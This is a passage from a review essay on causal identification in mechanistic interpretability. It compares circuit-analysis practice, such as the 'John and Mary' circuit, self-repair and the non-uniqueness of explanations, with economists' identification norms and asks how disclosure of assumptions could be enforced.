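| Deleting what a probe found | Performance falls | The concept sits in one place, and the deletion removed all of it |

### How strong is the audit?

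Lin and Liu first had one coder search the main text of ten papers to show that authors rarely state such assumptions. None of the papers had a dedicated section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some. Five treated a validation metric as support for a causal claim without saying what else the claim required, and three more treated one as support but added caveats. The other two kept validation and identification separate, and both were critiques of existing methods.

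Two coders then classified 30 papers and again found no dedicated section in any of them. Either 19 or 26 of the papers used metrics in place of identification, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements. By the stricter count, all six papers on sparse autoencoders did this, but only two of the seven on activation patching did, where researchers had already published warnings about misleading patches.

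The larger audit is weak evidence. Its coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and type of method. An abstract hardly ever mentions a numbered section in the main text, so the zero out of 30 was almost guaranteed. A paper whose abstract quotes a faithfulness score may also discuss its assumptions at length.

The coders often disagreed, too. On whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, they gave the same answer 57 per cent of the time, when chance alone would have produced about 42 per cent. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement they covered:

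(0.57 − 0.42) ÷ (1 − 0.42) ≈ 0.26

When another person recoded the 30 papers, their agreement with the settled labels was low (kappa = 0.08). Lin and Liu argue that this disagreement shows how unclear current papers are. It may equally show that the coding rules are unclear, which would be a problem for any reviewer applying them.

Lin and Liu deliberately picked the remaining ten papers, those with a main-text search, so this sample can't show how common the omission is. Even if ten randomly chosen papers all lacked such a section, a quarter of the papers in the field could still have one. Lin and Liu accept that they have not measured prevalence and say their case is mainly conceptual.

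### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi and colleagues begin with the wording of claims. They borrow a three-level ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and illustrate it with refusal. (A jailbreak is a prompt that tricks a model into answering a request it would normally refuse.)

| Level | Question | What a positive result supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do activations at this layer predict refusal? | Refusal is decodable here | The layer computes refusal |
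| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | The change affects refusal on prompts like those tested | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or it will stop new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | For one successful jailbreak, what change would have produced a refusal? | This change would have worked on this prompt | It would work on other prompts |

Evidence from one level does not support a claim from a higher one. Evidence at the right level may still be insufficient, because several mechanisms can respond identically to every experiment run so far. Joshi and colleagues call a set of such mechanisms an equivalence class and want authors to say which alternatives they have not ruled out.

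*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model translating "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish. The model has to choose a gender for the doctor, and a certain neuron makes it choose the masculine. Suppose all the doctors in the training data are men and all the men are doctors. The explanations "this neuron detects doctors" and "this neuron detects men" then fit the data equally well, but only the first would mean that the model infers gender from the job. A more accurate score on the same data won't separate them, but sentences about female doctors and male nurses might.

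In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. They found that 53.5 per cent of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed, or 47 per cent if common phrases such as "the circuit" are read charitably. A typical case is a probe result reported as "the model encodes X".

Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, did the original coding under human oversight. When seven models repeated it with fixed instructions, their figures ranged from 34 to 66 per cent. The instructions also conflict with the paper's own checklist for authors. They put "encodes" at the top of the ladder, while the checklist classes "X encodes Y" as association, so an author could follow the checklist and still count as overclaiming. The study shows that the field's most common verbs have no settled meaning. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge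 that it does not show the findings are wrong.

### A worked example: the "John and Mary" circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known circuit. It traces GPT-2 small's completion "Mary" to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. In the paper's account, some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others reduce attention to the repeated name, and "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output.

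They scored the model by its logit difference, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities it gives "Mary" and "John". The average was 3.56, which corresponds to "Mary" being about 35 times as likely as "John". To test the circuit alone, they replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The average score fell by 0.46, to 3.10.

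Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, uses a common formula to turn such scores into a normalised patching effect:

recovery = (patched score − corrupted score) ÷ (clean score − corrupted score)

The clean score is the model's normal score, and the corrupted score is its score on a prompt altered to remove the answer. The circuit-only run can serve as the patched run here. Wang and colleagues did not need a corrupted score for their test, so the values in the first column are invented.

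| Corrupted score | Calculation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.10 ÷ 2.56 | 0.82 |
| 0 (no preference between the names) | 3.10 ÷ 3.56 | 0.87 |
| −3.56 (an equally strong preference for "John") | 6.66 ÷ 7.12 | 0.94 |

The circuit and its score are the same in every row, so a reader who sees only "94 per cent recovery" still needs to know what the researcher compared it with.

Wang and colleagues knew that a circuit could do well on such a test and still be only part of the story. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, and either can produce the full score of 3.56. A researcher who finds only C₁ will get a perfect result. They therefore added a test of completeness. For any set of heads K within the circuit C, removing K should affect the circuit and the whole model M alike, so that

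|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

is small, where F is the average logit difference. In the example, removing C₁ leaves the claimed circuit with nothing and a score of 0, while the model still scores 3.56 by using C₂.

The real circuit passed the completeness test when the researchers removed heads at random or a whole functional group at a time. It failed when they searched, one head at a time, for the sets whose removal did the most damage, which produced gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original score. A smaller circuit that was about as faithful did worse on the random and group removals, so the completeness test showed a difference between the two circuits that the faithfulness test had not.

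Their third test, minimality, checks whether every head contributes. For each head, they looked for a set of other heads whose removal would make that head's contribution visible. All 26 passed, though the smallest contributions were only about 1 per cent of the original score.

Lin and Liu use Wang and colleagues' paper as their main example, but some of what they write about it is wrong. They describe the circuit as 10 heads and say that Wang and colleagues "never engaged" with the possibility of parallel pathways. But Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers at once, saw the score drop by only 5 per cent, and found eight backup heads that had taken over. They also designed a completeness test with this problem in mind and reported that the circuit failed it, yet the audit records no falsification test for the paper. Joshi and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that other pathways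 can be sufficient. Lin and Liu are right that the paper has no numbered list of assumptions.

### How certain is the score?

A recovery score is an average over the prompts a researcher happened to run, so it has sampling error. Asiaee's method first requires her to declare the estimand, by stating which prompts and which interventions the average covers. It then gives an error guarantee. For scores between 0 and 1, n runs and a 5 per cent risk of error, the true average lies within

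√(ln(2 ÷ 0.05) ÷ 2n)

of the measured one. With 2,000 runs the margin is 0.030.

That guarantee holds only if the researcher fixes the number of runs in advance. If she keeps checking and stops when the result looks good, she has many chances to be fooled, much like an economist who tries several regressions. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which are wide enough to stay valid however often she checks. The simplest kind raises the margin to about 0.070. A version that accounts for how little the scores vary reduces it to about 0.005.

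Asiaee tested circuits of 3 to 13 heads on the "John and Mary" task, copying the heads' values from the clean prompt into the corrupted one. The 3-head circuit recovered 0.964 of the score and the 13-head circuit 0.972, and the method certified that both exceeded 0.95. These figures are higher than the 0.87 for Wang and colleagues' 26 heads partly because the experiment is easier. The three heads are name movers, which act near the end of the computation, so copying their values supplies an almost finished answer, whichever heads computed it.

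A researcher could therefore be almost certain of both results and still not know which circuit better describes the model. Asiaee says that the method deals with estimation, not identification. However, the method makes one kind of assumption harder to hide. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, Asiaee removed half the units in one layer. The reduced network agreed with the original 99 per cent of the time when each remaining unit had a 10 per cent chance of having its value swapped, but only 69 per cent of the time when that chance was 50 per cent. Calling a circuit "faithful" therefore means little unless the author states the chance of swapping used in the test.

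### What the circuit paper would have disclosed

Under Lin and Liu's protocol, the abstract would call the "John and Mary" result a causal claim and name the strategy, which was to replace the values of selected heads using matched prompts. A numbered section might then list these assumptions. The last column gives the current evidence, much of it from the original paper.

| Assumption | Evidence |
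|---|---|
| 1. No heads outside the circuit do important work | The search for damaging sets found gaps of up to 3.09 |
| 2. Removing heads doesn't activate idle ones | Backup heads take over when the name movers are gone |
| 3. Attention heads are the right parts to study | The model fails if all but the first of the layers between the heads are disabled together |
| 4. Preferring "Mary" to "John" captures the task | "Mary" gets 49 per cent of the probability on average, and the score ignores every other word |
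| 5. The replacement values neither help nor hinder the circuit | They help it on some prompts |
| 6. The 15 sentence templates stand for the task in general | The heads carry over to new prompts better than the explanation does |

The first two assumptions fail at least in part, so calling these heads "the circuit" is too strong. The evidence still supports the claim that they account for most of the model's performance on these templates.

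The evidence on the last two comes from Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They added words that repeated the correct name, such as "Mary was happy", just before the part where John hands over the drink. If the circuit worked by discarding repeated names, it should have failed.

| Prompt | Whole model's score | Circuit's score | Circuit ÷ model |
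|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| "Mary" appears twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| "Mary" appears three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The circuit did better than the model it was supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the test, which replaced everything outside the circuit and so cut off every input to the duplicate-detecting heads except the second "John". The whole model detected that both names were repeated, and its prediction became less certain, but the isolated circuit could detect only the repeated "John" and kept predicting "Mary".

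Wang and colleagues had tried similar prompts on the whole model, which preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, but they did not run the isolated circuit on them. If they had written down the fifth assumption, they would have had a reason to run that test, though this is easy to say in hindsight, and an author can state an assumption without thinking of the right test. Nainani and colleagues did find all the original heads again when they searched for new circuits on the altered prompts, along with some extra connections.

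The ratio above 1 was the warning sign. Asiaee's score would have hidden it by capping recovery at 1, so an author should also report the raw scores.

The choice of replacement value can matter even more. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than giving them values from other prompts. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) also found that evidence for a circuit changes with defensible analysis choices.

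Newer papers have improved on the 2022 tests. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) uses the same three criteria but adds confidence intervals and compares its circuit with random sets of heads. A set of 79 heads kept about 60 per cent of the model's preference for the right answer, while a random set did hardly better than no heads. A set of 189 heads showed a stronger preference than the whole model. The other heads may weaken that preference, or the replacement values may have strengthened it, as they did for Nainani and colleagues.

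### Isn't this engineering?

Some researchers would say they want tools rather than explanations. In 2025 Neel Nanda and colleagues argued that the field should choose practical tasks as stand-ins for its larger goals and judge methods by how well they perform on those tasks. Lin and Liu's protocol covers only papers that make causal claims, so it does not apply to such work. An author can report that a feature steers the model without claiming anything further.

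Joshi and colleagues are stricter. They argue that success on a stand-in task matters only if it carries over to the real goal, and that showing this requires ruling out internal explanations that would work on the stand-in task but fail on the real goal. They cite probes built on SAE features that stopped working when the data changed. But an engineer can also discover such failures by testing on more kinds of data, without a theory of the mechanism. Joshi and colleagues concede that broad testing is part of the answer, and that nobody has yet shown that their framework predicts failures in advance. Their argument is strongest where the important cases can't be tested beforehand, such as jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet.

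### Is it too early?

Lin and Liu answer that authors would only be writing down what their experiments already assume. But they overlook a difference from economics, where Imbens and Angrist proved that their four assumptions are enough to identify the average effect on compliers. Lin and Liu list assumptions for activation patching but don't prove that together they single out a mechanism. Not every claim needs all of these assumptions, either. A paper must assume the circuit is complete to claim "this is the circuit," but not to claim "patching these heads changes the answer."

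Some theorems exist. Joshi and colleagues describe a kind of SAE trained on pairs of texts that differ in several concepts. Under stated conditions, the SAE provably recovers the concepts that vary, apart from their order and scale. But if tone and topic always change together in the data, it can't separate them. Even when the SAE recovers a concept, that doesn't show that the model uses it.

Without a general theorem, a paper should keep its claims modest, but it should still state its assumptions. Angrist and Krueger defended their "identification strategy" several years before a theorem showed whose effect it measured, and critics could already attack it.

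Authors can also choose claims that experiments can settle. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) registered claims of the form "at most k heads suffice" before running the tests. One working set of heads is enough to establish such a claim, and the set need not be unique. Three models from one family recalled facts with at least 99.9 per cent accuracy, but one needed two heads and the others three. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) set numerical pass marks before its analysis and credits them with three of its most useful results, because a failed test could not later be reported as a weaker success.

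### Would it become boilerplate?

Economists' experience is a reason to worry. Reported instrument strengths have bunched just above the customary threshold of 10, and according to *Estimating Causal Effects with Observational Data* (2025), applied economists still often write of "effects" and "impacts" without a valid or properly described identification strategy. Lin and Liu want reviewers to distinguish real disclosures from perfunctory ones, but they also supply templates for authors to copy into their papers, which makes perfunctory disclosures easier to write.

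Requirements that readers can check are harder to satisfy with boilerplate. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) asks authors to report their interventions, thresholds, data and code so that an auditor can recalculate the results. It also asks for controls that should fail, and rejects any circuit explanation that still holds when the network's weights are random.

An assumption should also be worded specifically enough for critics to test it. "We assume that the circuit is complete" could appear in any paper and gives critics nothing specific to check. A testable version would state that no removal of heads will open a gap of more than 0.5 between the circuit and the model. Wang and colleagues searched for such gaps and found one of 3.09.

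## What changes when the researcher can intervene on everything?

Wang and colleagues could search for damaging sets of heads because they could switch off any heads and run the same sentence again. No economist can do this with a person, and the standard designs of the credibility revolution all work around that limit.

### Both outcomes for the same prompt

A trained model's weights are fixed, so the same prompt always gives the same activations and the same probabilities for the next word. A researcher can run a prompt normally, run it again with one internal value changed, and subtract. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, define the total effect of changing a component Z from z to z′ on an output Y, for a prompt u, as

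Y(u | do(Z = z′)) − Y(u | do(Z = z))

where do( ) means that the researcher sets the value herself. This is Y(1) − Y(0) for a single case, the quantity that economists can never observe.

Selection bias disappears, because the same prompts serve as both the treatment and control groups. Instruments are also unnecessary, because every intervention takes effect.

The researcher can also measure effects on individual cases, not just the average. An economist might find from a trial that a course had no effect on average pay, but not know whether it did nothing for anyone or helped half the people and harmed the rest. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) replaced the output of single attention heads and plotted the result for each of 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The effect of losing the same head varied greatly between tokens.

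Joshi and colleagues still call counterfactual claims about models "largely unverifiable" without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic when the intervention changes specified activations, since the researcher can make the change and observe the result. Their view is more reasonable when the intervention is on a concept. For example, to learn whether a model would have refused a request if it had represented the request as harmful, the researcher needs to know which activations represent harm.

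### What counts as a treatment?

The bookkeeping course existed before any economist studied it, but inside a network the researcher has to decide what to treat as a variable. It could be a neuron, an attention head, a whole layer or a direction that involves many neurons. McGrath and colleagues describe causal analysis of networks as almost the opposite of the usual kind, because they know every parameter exactly but the parameters have no obvious meaning. They intervened on whole layers, which they admitted was probably too coarse.

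The choice of what to remove can change the answer. Suppose one head in a layer adds 2 to the score of the right word and another subtracts 2. Removing the whole layer leaves the score unchanged, even though removing either head alone would change it by 2.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt an assumption researchers often make when they look for features in what a single layer writes, which is that later layers build on it. The paper compares the directions of different layers' contributions over about 100,000 tokens, using a measure that is 1 when the directions are the same, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. In five of seven model families, neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, so each layer tended to undo part of what the previous one had written. This pattern was absent early in training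 and grew stronger as training went on. GPT-2, the model used in much of the best-known circuit research, does not show it.

Their interpretation is that each layer produces candidate features and the next layer removes the unsuitable ones. This is more speculative than the measurement, but if it is right, a feature found in one layer may be largely gone by the next, and a researcher would be wrong to treat it as a lasting part of the computation.

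### States the network never reaches

A natural experiment studies a treatment that somebody received, but an interpretability researcher can set an activation to a value it would never take, or combine values that never occur together. The network still produces an output, but that output may reveal little about how the network normally works.

Rushing and Nanda found an example in a step that researchers often ignore. Before predicting a word, a model divides its accumulated activations by a measure of their overall size, S. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the division leaves everything else larger. If S′ is the size after removal, then

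change in score = (S ÷ S′ − 1) × original score + (S ÷ S′) × change in the head's own contribution

Suppose the right word has a score of 10, of which the head contributes 0.5.

| S ÷ S′ | Effect on the original score | Loss of the head's contribution | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 1.02 | +0.20 | −0.51 | −0.31 |
| 1.06 | +0.60 | −0.53 | +0.07 |

A 2 per cent change in scale hides more than a third of the head's effect. With a 6 per cent change, removing a helpful head seems to improve the model. Rushing and Nanda saw this in a small model when they set a head's output to zero, even though no later component could compensate.

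The replacement value matters. On the tokens where another head in the same model contributed most, setting its output to zero pushed the ratio above 1 in every case, using its average output did so in 99 per cent of cases, and using its output from unrelated text did so in 91 per cent. Values from real text therefore distort the scale least often. But combining one head's value from one text with all the other values from another may still create a state that no text would produce.

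### When either of two components is enough

Suppose components A and B can each make a model complete a sentence with "Mary".

| A | B | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | Mary |
| Off | On | Mary |
| On | Off | Mary |
| Off | Off | Wrong |

The table contains every potential outcome, so there is nothing left to estimate. But removing A has no effect if B is running and destroys the behaviour if B is not. A researcher who removes one component at a time will therefore conclude that neither matters, while one who looks for a single sufficient component may try A first, succeed, and conclude that A is the mechanism. "The effect of A" is not a complete estimand unless the researcher specifies whether B is running.

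*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and separates it from underspecification, in which several explanations fit because there is too little evidence to choose between them. A probe that might be detecting either refusal or a hostile tone is underspecified. The proposed remedy for underspecification is to restrict which explanations are admissible, for instance by preferring simpler ones. The remedy for overdetermination is to run further, better-targeted interventions on the network.

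In the example, removing both components is the only extra experiment needed. A real model has too many combinations to try. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 groups of three and more than 10⁴³ possible sets.

Removing a component can have no effect for other reasons. McGrath and colleagues illustrate two of them with a toy model whose output is x + f, where f is a later component that can respond to x. Suppose x is normally 3.

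| Wiring | Normal run | With x removed |
|---|---|---|
| Backup: f replaces x if x is missing | 3 + 0 = 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 |
| Erasure: f cancels x | 3 − 3 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

The total effect of x is zero in both cases. To measure its direct effect, the researcher removes x while holding f at its normal value, and the output falls by 3 in both cases. She can tell the two kinds of wiring apart by reading f during the normal run, where it is 0 in the first case and −3 in the second. An economist studying one firm cannot hold the responses of all the other firms fixed or observe what each would have done.

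### Self-repair in real models

McGrath and colleagues found both kinds of wiring in a Google DeepMind model with 7 billion weights. They gave it 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. When they replaced the output of attention layers in the middle of the network, later layers made up for roughly 70 per cent of the loss. Another attention layer often contributed more than usual, while some later layers that normally pushed against the answer pushed less.

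Some researchers had suspected that models have backups because of dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation.

Rushing and Nanda then tested single heads on ordinary text in several families of models. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct word's score minus the change in the head's own contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but it was incomplete and erratic. On some tokens the rest of the model overcompensated, so removing the head improved the prediction.

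Some of this repair does not involve a backup component taking over. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30 per cent of the repair to the change of scale described above. Patrawala and colleagues found that a layer adjusts its correction to the strength of the previous layer's contribution, even when nothing has been removed. If a researcher weakens the first layer, the second has less to cancel, which will look like repair. A small effect from removing a component is therefore poor evidence that the component is unimportant, but it does not prove that a hidden backup exists.

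### How many explanations fit?

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* shows how bad the problem can get when researchers check every candidate. Its example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers ran every possible sub-network by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each unit as a logical operation, such as AND or OR, that fit its activations. The 85 sub-networks had 45,543 valid readings in total, an average of about 536 each.

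They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for places in the network that matched them. A match counted only if intervening on a step in the algorithm and on the corresponding activations in the network always gave the same output. Both algorithms passed, in 159 different placements.

The ambiguity was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches to an algorithm from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced these numbers, perhaps because it left fewer units idle, but did not remove the ambiguity. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

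These totals overstate the disagreement somewhat, because two circuits that differ by a single connection count as different explanations. Some of the findings are also compatible, since all 85 sub-networks may be able to compute XOR alone. The contradiction arises when a researcher calls one of them *the* circuit, or says that a unit computes AND when another valid reading has it computing something else. The paper leaves open whether an explanation needs to be unique, and notes that physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that make the same predictions.

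### When any algorithm fits any network

Matching a network to an algorithm requires a translation between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. Researchers usually allow only linear translations, which in effect rotate the activations to a new set of axes. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without that restriction. They proved that any algorithm for a task can then be matched perfectly to any network that performs it, given five assumptions:

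- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- Every layer has some activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The algorithm's steps can be laid out in the order of the network's layers.
- The network gives the right answers.

The second and third assumptions show roughly why the result holds. If a layer's activations still contain the whole input, a sufficiently flexible translation can recover the input, compute what the algorithm would do, and select activations that produce that answer. The match then comes from the translation, so it provides no evidence about how the network computes its answer.

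Sutter and colleagues tested this on the "John and Mary" task. They used a flexible translation to match an algorithm to language models with random weights and got 100 per cent accuracy under intervention, even though these models cannot do the task. The result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes the network gives the right answers.

Accuracy fell from perfect to low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared while the researchers were fitting the translation. A test on new material can therefore expose some empty matches, and the theorem does not cover such tests.

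Restricting the translation to linear maps also helps. As one model learned the task, the accuracy of the linear match rose roughly in step with the model's own performance, while the flexible match was nearly perfect throughout. Sutter and colleagues say this makes linearity intuitively attractive, but they cannot justify the intuition formally. Assuming linearity is much like assuming an exclusion restriction in economics. The assumption rules out rival explanations, but the researcher has to defend it on other grounds because the fit alone cannot show that it is true.

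### Where economists' designs apply directly

All the interventions so far were on a finished model. To find out what a model would have been like without a certain passage in its training data, a researcher would have to train it again, which may be far too expensive. The results of retraining also vary with the random starting weights and the order of the data, so averaging over many runs describes a type of model and not the particular one she wants to understand. For that model, she is in the economist's position of seeing only one potential outcome.

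*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) uses difference-in-differences to measure memorisation, defined as how much training on a passage changes the model's ability to predict it. The treated group is the passages the model sees at a given step, and the comparison group is passages it never trains on.

Suppose the average log-probability rises from −300 to −280 for the trained passages and from −310 to −300 for the untrained ones. The model has improved by 10 on text in general, so memorisation accounts for the other 10 of the trained passages' rise.

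The design requires parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have improved equally if the model had trained on neither. This is easier to believe than it was for restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, because developers shuffle the training data at random. The design also requires that a passage have no effect before the model trains on it. A model can't learn from a passage it hasn't reached, whereas employers may react to a law before it takes effect. Since different passages enter training at different steps, Lesci and colleagues used one of the newer estimators that economists developed for staggered policies, and compared each group only with passages that the model never trained on.

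They applied it to Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, using 14,300 passages from the training data and 2,000 that the models had not been trained on. Larger models memorised more and retained it for longer, while the smallest showed no lasting memorisation. The remaining memorisation levelled off after about 25,000 further training steps. By the end of the first pass through the data, the models had lost many early passages and retained the most recent ones most strongly. A developer who must train on sensitive text should therefore use it early. An earlier study by Stella Biderman and colleagues had found that training order made no difference. Lesci and colleagues attributed the conflicting results to different measures and statistical methods. They could also predict the pattern in the 12-billion-weight model from one with 410 million weights.

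A second study by Lesci, Meister and colleagues, *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025), used a regression discontinuity. Before training, developers build a vocabulary of text fragments. A common procedure adds fragments one at a time, in an order that depends on how often they occur, and stops at a preset number such as 32,000. A model reads "hello" as one unit if it is in the vocabulary, and otherwise may read it as "he" and "llo". The study compared fragments just above and just below the cutoff, which should be nearly alike. Comparing all the fragments in the vocabulary with all those outside it would mix the effect of inclusion with the effect of being common.

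In a model with 57 million weights, the characters of fragments just inside the vocabulary had an average log-probability of −7.72, compared with −10.60 for those just outside. The gap of 2.88 means that including a fragment in the vocabulary made the same characters about 18 times as probable. In a model with 850 million weights, the gap was about 1, or a factor of 2.7. A perfect model would show no gap, because the text is the same however it is divided. In the smaller model, the gap fell sharply at the start of training and then slowly widened, even as the model improved.

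The main assumption is that nothing else jumps at the cutoff. This assumption is safer here than in Chilean schools, where families could choose which side of the cutoff to be on. The estimate was unstable with fewer than 500 fragments in the comparison but stabilized once there were at least 1,000 on each side, and more flexible curves gave similar answers. The estimate strictly applies only to fragments near the cutoff, much as LATE applies only to compliers, though the trend on either side was almost flat.

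Lesci and colleagues still had to train their own models, because developers rarely publish which fragments would have come next on the list. But they needed only one training run per model, instead of a new run for every fragment.

Experiments that need less compute may reduce the need for such designs. *Train Once, Answer All (2025)* proposes running many experiments in a single training run, for example by adding a different set of texts for each. It reproduced the results of five earlier studies this way, with little effect on the model's overall performance. But researchers have to plan such experiments before training starts. For a model that somebody else has already trained, they depend on whatever lotteries and cutoffs its developers happened to use.

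## Who could enforce such a norm in interpretability?

A rule about stating assumptions changes little if authors can ignore it without penalty. Each group that could penalize them in economics has a rough counterpart in interpretability.

| In economics | Nearest counterpart in interpretability | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Seminar audiences | Online forums and chat servers | An author can leave a comment unanswered |
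| Journal editors and referees | Conference and workshop reviewers | The paper is often public already |
| Data editors | AI agents that rerun an author's code | They have no say over publication |
| Doctoral advisers | Supervisors, public courses and forums | Newcomers can start without an adviser |
| Government evaluators | Government AI institutes and developers' safety teams | They can test a model's behaviour directly |

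### Ways round a referee

Interpretability researchers publish at fast machine-learning conferences and their workshops, in preprints, on forums and on company websites. Barez and colleagues colour-code the works in their overview of methods by whether they were formally published, and the field relies on both kinds. Several founding studies appeared in *Distill*, an online publication, from 2017. In January 2024, Anthropic researchers reported on the company's own site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, that they had tried to understand small networks that read handwritten digits, found it harder than expected and moved on to language models. A journal might well have declined a report of failure, so publishing without a referee has some value.

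Conference reviewers can still reject a paper, but rejection probably hurts an interpretability researcher less than it would hurt an economist. According to its *Call for Papers*, BlackboxNLP, a workshop on the inner workings of language models, took full papers until 17 July 2026 and promised decisions by 8 September. It also accepts two-page abstracts without double-blind review. The Actionable Interpretability Workshop treats its papers as non-archival, so researchers can submit the same work elsewhere. A researcher rejected by one venue can try another within months, and colleagues may already have built on the preprint.

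Reviewers are also short of time. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) reports that submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, rose from 1,420 in 2013 to 21,575 in 2025. It adds that reviewers often can't run an author's code even when they have it.

A conference could still enforce disclosure through a checklist. NeurIPS makes authors fill one in, and *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reprints a completed copy. One question is whether the paper gives enough information for others to reproduce its main results. The conference requires "some reasonable avenue for reproducibility", which need not be code. Authors answer the questions themselves and add a short justification. A question about the assumptions behind a causal claim would fit easily into the same form.

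*An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (2026) suggests a similar device for opinion papers. Each introduction would end with a sentence naming an observation or experiment that would undermine the central claim, and reviewers would return papers for revision if that sentence was missing or empty. Writing it would take a serious author very little effort. However, self-certification is easy to fake, and someone would still have to read the answers.

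Requiring papers to meet a minimum standard would be much harder than requiring disclosure. Lee and colleagues rate four families of interpretability methods on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict new behaviour. None of the four meets all three criteria. A conference that demanded all three today would have to reject most interpretability papers, so disclosure is a more realistic first step.

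### What newcomers learn

Economists passed on their norm largely from adviser to student. Interpretability is easier to enter than economics. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* describes forums and chat servers where beginners can talk to experts, and a public curriculum, ARENA, that teaches the standard experimental methods. It argues that these resources teach people how to run experiments but not how to audit them systematically.

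Teaching may be the easiest thing to change, and changing it wouldn't require any editor's agreement. Barez and colleagues have released notebooks of worked examples that reproduce key findings, and a course could build on material like this. After a student finds a circuit, the instructor could ask for a different circuit that passes the same test. The student would then learn about rival explanations before writing a first paper.

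The ambiguity of the word "mechanistic" is a small obstacle to enforcing such a norm. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) distinguish four uses of the word. The narrowest technical use requires a causal claim, a broader one covers any study of a model's internals, and another refers to a cultural movement. An editor who wanted "mechanistic" papers to defend an identification strategy would first have to decide which papers count as mechanistic.

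Many researchers also bring habits from machine learning. *The worst of both worlds* (Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2022) compared how research goes wrong in machine learning and psychology. Psychologists usually made causal claims about human behaviour, often from small samples and noisy measurements, and considered a result worth reporting if it passed a significance threshold. Machine-learning researchers proposed a procedure and showed that it beat earlier ones on a benchmark, a shared task with a fixed scoring rule. As a safeguard, they tested models on data not used to train them.

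Psychologists trusted too much in randomisation, and machine-learning researchers in separate test data. A psychologist who randomised properly could still choose which outliers to drop after seeing the results. Keeping test data separate didn't stop a machine-learning researcher from filtering the data in a way that made the task easier. Some people in machine learning joked about "graduate student descent", meaning trial and error by students until the score improved. Researchers in both fields implied that their findings held well beyond the data they had studied, but often left out the details a critic would need to refute them.

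Hullman and colleagues were more hopeful about machine learning, because its researchers want systems that work and so have a reason to fix failures with better methods. This incentive is weaker in interpretability. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) points out that new methods elsewhere in machine learning have to show gains on established benchmarks, while interpretability has no agreed signal of success. Interpretability researchers also often make the kind of causal claims psychologists make, and reviewers trained in machine learning judge them. Hullman and colleagues warned about this situation, in which one field borrows another's methods without learning their limits.

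### Two accepted papers, one behaviour

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* opens with a conflict that peer review missed. In 2023 Bilal Chughtai and colleagues explained how small networks learn the operations of a mathematical group, such as working out the combined effect of two successive shuffles of a few cards. In 2024 Stander and colleagues gave a conflicting account of the mechanism. Both papers had passed peer review and looked credible. A third paper, in 2025, brought the two accounts under one framework and found that each was partly right. The first two papers had used such different experimental methods that nobody could have compared their results directly.

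A referee can approve a paper because its explanation fits the experiments, without asking which other explanations would also fit. If both teams had listed the explanations their experiments left open, readers might have seen earlier that the two accounts could be compatible. But ordinary publishing settled the matter in about two years. The case is good evidence that a paper can be accepted without showing that its mechanism is the only one that fits, but it is weaker evidence that the field needs a new institution.

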